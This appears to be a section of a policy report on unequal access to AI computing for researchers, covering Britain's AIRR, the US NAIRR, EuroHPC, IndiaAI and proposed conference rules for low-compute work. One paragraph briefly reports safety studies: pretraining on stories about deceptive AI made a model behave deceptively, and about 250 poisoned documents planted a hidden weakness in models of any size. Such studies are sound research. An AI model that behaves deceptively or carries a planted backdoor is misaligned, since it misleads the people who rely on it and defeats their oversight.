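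No survey seems to have measured what universities spend on agents or how many projects they turn down for lack of tokens, but there are some figures from companies. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a research executive at Nvidia, as saying that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. Some heavy users of agents had monthly bills above $150,000, as much as the engineer in the earlier example costs in a year. They may have used agents wastefully, so their bills are a poor estimate of what good research requires.

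Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, reports that OpenAI will give 100,000 researchers free use of its leading models through 2027. That could help many people, but a doctoral student who starts in 2026 may still need the models after that. Carrigan, in *How will universities ration internal access to LLMs?*, expects AI companies to stop selling inference below cost, which would force universities to decide who gets to use the models.

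Token prices fell sharply during 2026, so rationing may not come soon. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, argues that lower prices alone will not close the gap in access. Cheaper tokens help a group that needs 17 agents to check a dataset, but not one trying to beat a company to a proof, because the company can also afford more agents.

Studies that count GPUs will miss this kind of inequality. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers who use models only through a company's servers may report no hardware, even when their work depends on enormous amounts of computing.

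## Public computing and publication rules meant to widen access

Governments have mostly tried to narrow the compute divide by buying or borrowing chips and lending them to researchers, usually for free. These programmes have given hundreds of groups GPU-hours that many could not have bought, but there is little evidence yet on whether they reach the universities that had the least computing power. Some researchers also want conferences to change how they judge papers, so that people with few chips can compete.

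### How researchers get time on a shared machine

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn at the University of Cambridge has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Under the official guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, academics, public researchers, and small and medium-sized firms can use them if their project takes place in Britain and aims to benefit the country. Access is free, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

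Applicants choose an application route based on their project's size and purpose. Those who succeed get a fixed number of GPU-hours to use by a deadline. They submit jobs to a queue, and software starts each job when enough GPUs are free.

| Route | Meant for | GPU-hours | Time limit | 7-billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | first-time users; testing code | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 2 |
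| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | up to 20,000 | 3 months | nearly 5 |
| Innovator | larger research projects | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 12–36 |

The last column uses the 4,100 H100 hours from the earlier cost table because the GH200 contains a GPU of the same generation. The thirty-run comparison of two training methods, which would cost about $336,000 in rent, would fit within the largest Innovator award, but that route closed to applications in January 2026. This left Gateway as the only one of the three routes for academics, and it is too small for such a study. The government also runs separate competitions, such as DSIT's *AI for Science Priority Research Call for Compute* (2025), for projects in areas it has chosen.

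The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with federal supercomputers, and with cloud credits and models that companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, launched it as a pilot in January 2024.

Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes the application process. Academics, non-profits and public agencies can apply, as can small firms that hold federal grants. Graduate students need a letter from their adviser. A request takes three pages, and reviewers decide by the end of the following month. Start-up allocations last about three months and research allocations about twelve. Recipients must publish their results. Granted sells grant-writing software, so it benefits from making an application sound worthwhile, but three pages is short for a research funding application.

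### Where small institutions drop out

A researcher first has to hear about the programme and find time to apply. Large universities often employ research-computing staff who help with this, while a small college may have nobody who has used a cluster.

Selection criteria can widen the gap in access. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot told applicants in its *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* that reviewers would consider the project's readiness and the team's experience with advanced computing. Both criteria make sense, because a team that can't get its code to run will waste the chips, but they also favour groups that already have chips to practise on. Reviewers considered need too, but a well-equipped university can show need if its project is very large.

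Deadlines cause trouble for people who teach. To use 10,000 GPU-hours in three months, a group has to keep four or five GPUs busy day and night. If it spends the first six weeks getting its software to work, it has to run eight or nine for the rest of the period.

That delay is quite likely, because a program that runs on one machine may not run on another. Dawn's Intel GPUs can't run code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, without changes. Isambard-AI has Nvidia GPUs, but its CPUs use the Arm design, so some packages built for standard servers need rebuilding.

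Eight universities in northern England have shared Bede, a smaller system. In August 2026, the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* reported that demand for Bede's newest chips exceeded supply, while its older V100s, which sit in servers with an unusual type of processor, had unused time. The total GPU-hours on a shared system can therefore overstate what researchers can use.

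Access can also end when a grant does. Bede's funding ran out in July 2026, and six of the eight universities agreed to keep it going for another year. Manchester's share rose from an eighth to a sixth, but the allocation for outside users was dropped, so researchers at universities outside the group had to find another machine.

### The evaluation of Britain's AI Research Resource

The British government hired the consultancy London Economics to assess whether AIRR had met its aims. Contracts Finder (2025) lists the contract at £265,224, running from February 2025 to March 2026. Isambard-AI became fully operational in July 2025, so the evaluators had less than nine months of full operation to study. They could judge in that time whether people can use the machine, but not the quality of most of the research done on it.

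The government published the evaluation in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the evaluation judged the £250 million first stage of the programme a clear success and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access, and about two-fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

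All these benefits are self-reported. Users who want more free computing time have a reason to praise the programme, and a survey of users leaves out the applicants who were turned away. The survey also can't show what users would have done without AIRR. Some would have dropped the project, but others would have rented chips or run a smaller experiment. A companion report's estimate that Britain's public investment in AI computing returns £6 for every £1 has the same problem, because the return depends on how much of the work would have happened anyway.

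Britain has more than 140 universities, so roughly 100 of them had no AIRR project. Which ones are missing matters more than how many, because some, such as music conservatoires, may have little use for a supercomputer. But if the missing universities have researchers who applied and failed, or never heard of the scheme, AIRR may have widened the gap between British universities while narrowing the gap between the best of them and industry. To settle this, the government would have to publish applications, awards and GPU-hours for each university, along with the chips each one already had.

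GPU-hours matter because a count of projects treats small and large ones alike. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a Manchester team that retrained a weather model to map air pollution, using eight GPUs for two days, or 384 GPU-hours. Researchers at University College London have used more than half a million GPU-hours to build language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish.

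Two of Bristol's examples show better than the survey does that public chips make new research possible. Geodesic Research trained language models from scratch and found that stories about deceptive AI led a model to behave deceptively. Adding just 0.1% of synthetic text about well-behaved AI had a strong effect in the other direction. In another study, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden weakness in a model, almost regardless of its size. Both teams had to control the main training run. But the second team included a leading AI company and a government institute, so it was not short of resources, and Bristol picked both examples to promote its machine.

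### Signs that the British machines are filling up

London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period it studied, but that demand was beginning to approach the limit. Bristol says that every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more requests than it could grant. Both can be true, because the users who are accepted may have plenty of capacity even when other applicants are turned away.

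Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that invests in start-ups and gives them computing time, is one source of new demand. Prima Mente, which is developing a blood test for dementia, received a million GPU-hours through the fund, enough for a hundred Gateway projects of the maximum size. The company's work could help many patients, but hours that go to start-ups are not available to universities.

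The government plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030 and to expand AIRR twentyfold, according to another answer published by Parallel Parliament. With twenty times as many chips, Isambard-AI would have about 109,000, an eighth of the 870,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI may have been using for research at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity had grown almost twentyfold in two years, so the public machines could expand as planned and still fall further behind.

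Estimates of how much computing Britain needs are much less reliable. Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis put current demand at 33–40 billion H100 hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting even the lower current figure would take 3.8 million H100s running constantly, more than twice as many as OpenAI had. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of demand, which would be 5 billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI and Dawn together can supply only about 57 million. The 15% may refer to something other than hours, and the total may cover far more than British researchers' own work. Planners would need to check how Technopolis arrived at the 33–40 billion figure before using it to plan a national computer.

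Researchers in other countries also have to queue for public computing. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that overstretched public supercomputers in Australia are pushing academics towards private facilities that may not suit their work.

### The American pilot and its successor

By September 2025 the NAIRR pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with computing, data or models, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, puts the total after two and a half years at about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. That total includes educators, so research use may not have doubled. NSF counts over 800 research projects.

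NAIRR's having users in all 50 states is weak evidence of who received the most computing time, because a state counts even if its only allocation went to a team at its richest university. NAIRR posts each successful applicant's name, affiliation and abstract online, so researchers could count the projects that went to small colleges. To judge whether the process was fair, they would also need the number of GPU-hours awarded and a list of rejected applicants.

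NSF has made some effort to bring in newcomers. One of its grants, *NAIRR Pilot Expansion*, gives $300,000 to a group led by the University of Hawaii at Hilo. The group will hold online discussions and support faculty at minority-serving institutions who want to use NAIRR in teaching AI. This addresses the first step at which small institutions drop out, though $300,000 is a small sum for a whole country.

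The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September NSF replaced it with an operations center, run by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will receive $35 million over five years to build a single website for applications, help and train users, and coordinate the suppliers. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the money is for running the resource, not for research or new machines. Granted thinks this is the right choice, since in its view the number of GPUs was never the main obstacle. A researcher at a small university had nowhere obvious to apply, nobody to ask when a job failed and no assurance that NAIRR would still exist in eighteen months. This fits the surveys in which researchers said they needed skilled people more than computing, but user support doesn't shorten the wait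 for computing time.

A month earlier, NSF had announced $100 million for state and regional hubs that combine universities, local government, companies and charities. Granted expects about ten awards of $4–12 million each over five years, with no more than one per state or region. That limit should stop a few famous universities from winning all the awards. However, the money covers coordination and training, and the members have to supply the computing. A region whose universities own few chips will need a rich partner to make a convincing proposal, and that partner may set the terms. Proposals were due on 4 November 2026, so there are no results to assess.

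### Europe and India

The European Union and its partner countries pool money through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. It cost around €500 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC paid half and distributes its share of the computing time to users across the participating countries, while Germany allocates the rest. A researcher in a small member state can therefore apply for time on a machine their country could not have built. But they compete with applicants from across the continent, many of whom have used supercomputers for decades.

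India subsidises the rental of computing power instead of building one large machine. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,400 crore (roughly $1.25 billion). Under it, private companies supply the GPUs and the state pays part of the bill for students, researchers, start-ups and public bodies. By late 2025 the government reported more than 38,000 GPUs at an average price of about ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar. At that rate the 7-billion-parameter run would cost roughly $3,000 instead of $11,000, although the average covers slower chips as well as H100s. The low price helps any group with a small grant but does less for a college with no research budget, which would be better off with a free allocation like AIRR's.

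### Comparison with a rich university

Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has 1,144 Nvidia GPUs, including 424 H200s and 384 H100s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Running continuously, they would supply about 10 million GPU-hours a year. Isambard-AI and Dawn together have 6,472 chips. Even if firms and public bodies used none of them, there would be about 150 for each of the 43 universities in the evaluation.

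The difference in convenience may matter as much. A Kempner user can normally run 16 GPUs at once. Over three months that comes to about 35,000 GPU-hours, three and a half times the largest Gateway award. The user also doesn't have to reapply for each project, and can start again after a mistake in the first month.

Even so, not all Harvard researchers have this access. The institute's affiliates get priority on the cluster, which is one reason Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size for the whole university. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, called demand for GPUs at Harvard "essentially infinite".

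The present cluster is also too small for some research questions. An account, which several users can share, can use up to 96 GPUs at a time. With 96 H100s, the 70-billion-parameter run from the earlier cost table would take about six months. Sabatini expects a larger cluster to allow projects that use many GPUs for months, which he says have been largely absent from academia.

Kempner's money comes from a $500 million gift by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Priscilla Chan. A Yale task force reported that $150 million of it was for 15 years of computing, including engineers' salaries. That averages $10 million a year for one institute, compared with $7 million a year for NAIRR's operations center, which serves the whole United States but owns no chips.

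### Objections to public computing

Allocation by merit tends to reward institutions that are already strong. A group with its own cluster can test its code, produce early results and write a better proposal. If it wins, the free hours lead to papers that help it win again. A government that mainly wants scientific results may accept this, because an experienced team is less likely to waste its time on the machine. One that wants to widen participation has to reserve part of the capacity for newcomers, as Gateway does in principle by welcoming first-time users. It could also choose by lottery among all proposals that meet a basic standard. A lottery would pass over some of the best proposals, but it would create two comparable groups, so evaluators could judge much better whether extra computing raises research output.

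Public programmes also depend on a few suppliers. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that took part in the American pilot. Granted describes one of Nvidia's contributions as at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. With eight GPUs per server, that would be about 23,000 GPU-hours, worth about $63,000 at the October rental price. For that amount, a company can get a group of young researchers used to its products. The company can also stop donating, and researchers who rely on its credits may hesitate to publish criticism of it.

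Using several suppliers reduces this dependence. AIRR already has Nvidia and Intel chips, and in August 2026 the government added AMD to its partners, according to the official page *AI Research Resource* (2026). But researchers must adapt their software to each additional type of chip, which is hardest for small groups without an engineer. A programme could pay engineers to adapt the software once for all its users, which would probably help small universities more than spending the same amount on chips.

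A single national machine creates another kind of dependence. Dima Damen, a computer scientist at Bristol who has used 180,000 GPU-hours to train models on human movement, said of Isambard-AI that "if it goes on holiday, my students can too". A long breakdown or a change of government priorities would stop many groups' work at once. Renting chips spreads this risk but exposes the programme to price jumps like those of 2026.

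A twentyfold expansion will also need more electricity, though less than twenty times as much if newer chips are more efficient. Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026) reports that a House of Lords committee is studying whether electricity costs and grid connections will hold back Britain's plans. Supporters of shared machines can argue that a busy national computer wastes less hardware than dozens of departmental ones that sit idle between deadlines. That is a good reason to share a given number of chips, but the case for buying twenty times as many has to depend on the value of the research.

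### Publication rules that need no new machines

Conferences could help researchers with few chips without buying hardware. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality*, a position paper at ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences, argues that compute inequality is a research problem in its own right. It proposes three norms: benchmark tracks for low-compute work, mandatory lightweight baselines, and standard reporting of compute and energy. It rejects the view that cheaper hardware or occasional cloud credits will solve the problem on their own. The performance effect is one reason to agree, since cheaper hardware also lets the largest laboratories do more. Another is that cloud credits often run out before a doctoral project ends.

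In a low-compute track, entrants compete under a fixed compute limit. A limit of 100 H100 hours each, worth $274, would allow one 1-billion-parameter run from the earlier cost table. The organisers would have to decide what counts towards the limit. If it covers only the final run, a rich team can try fifty designs beforehand and submit the best. If entrants may start from an open-weight model, the contest also rewards choosing the best one, which a company will have trained with far more compute than the limit allows.

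The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks entrants to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. The original rules limited data but not computing, and in the second year the organisers found that entries with more training compute tended to score higher. They later restricted how many times a model could go through the text. A conference could go further and retrain the entries itself. Retraining fifty entries at 100 hours each would cost about $14,000, which a large conference could afford, and using a fresh test set would reduce the benefit of secret preliminary runs.

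A separate track for low-compute papers could have less prestige than the main one. Hiring committees might count its papers for less, and its members might stop trying for the main track even when they had a good idea. But small-scale work already competes in the main track against papers with far larger experiments, and reviewers may ask for results the authors can't afford to produce. A conference could reduce both problems by giving low-compute papers the same status and telling reviewers not to demand larger runs unless a paper makes claims about large models.

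A lightweight baseline is a method that needs little computing, which authors run alongside their own. Suppose a new method scores 82% after 10,000 GPU-hours, and a well-tuned simple one scores 80% after 100. Readers can then see that the other 9,900 GPU-hours added two percentage points, and a small group can reproduce the simple method as a starting point. Requiring a baseline would add only 1% to the computing in this example. The rule would work badly if authors chose a weak baseline or tuned it carelessly, so reviewers would need an agreed standard for each kind of task. Where a method's advantage might appear only at scale, authors could run both methods at two or three sizes.

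Standard reporting of computing use revives the "price tag" that Schwartz and colleagues proposed in 2019. Voluntary reporting has not worked well, since most of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined omitted the number of GPUs used. NeurIPS has asked authors about their computing since 2021, but authors can withhold details if they explain why. A stricter rule would require them to report chip type, total GPU-hours (including failed and preliminary runs), and energy use, measured where possible.

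Companies may object that such figures reveal their methods to competitors, and a conference that required them might lose some of those companies' papers. The conference would also have trouble checking the figures. It could catch some false reports by requesting cluster logs at random, although a small group with a borrowed machine might find logs harder to produce than a company would. The rule would also have to cover models that run on a company's servers. Authors can usually get the token count and price for these from their bills.
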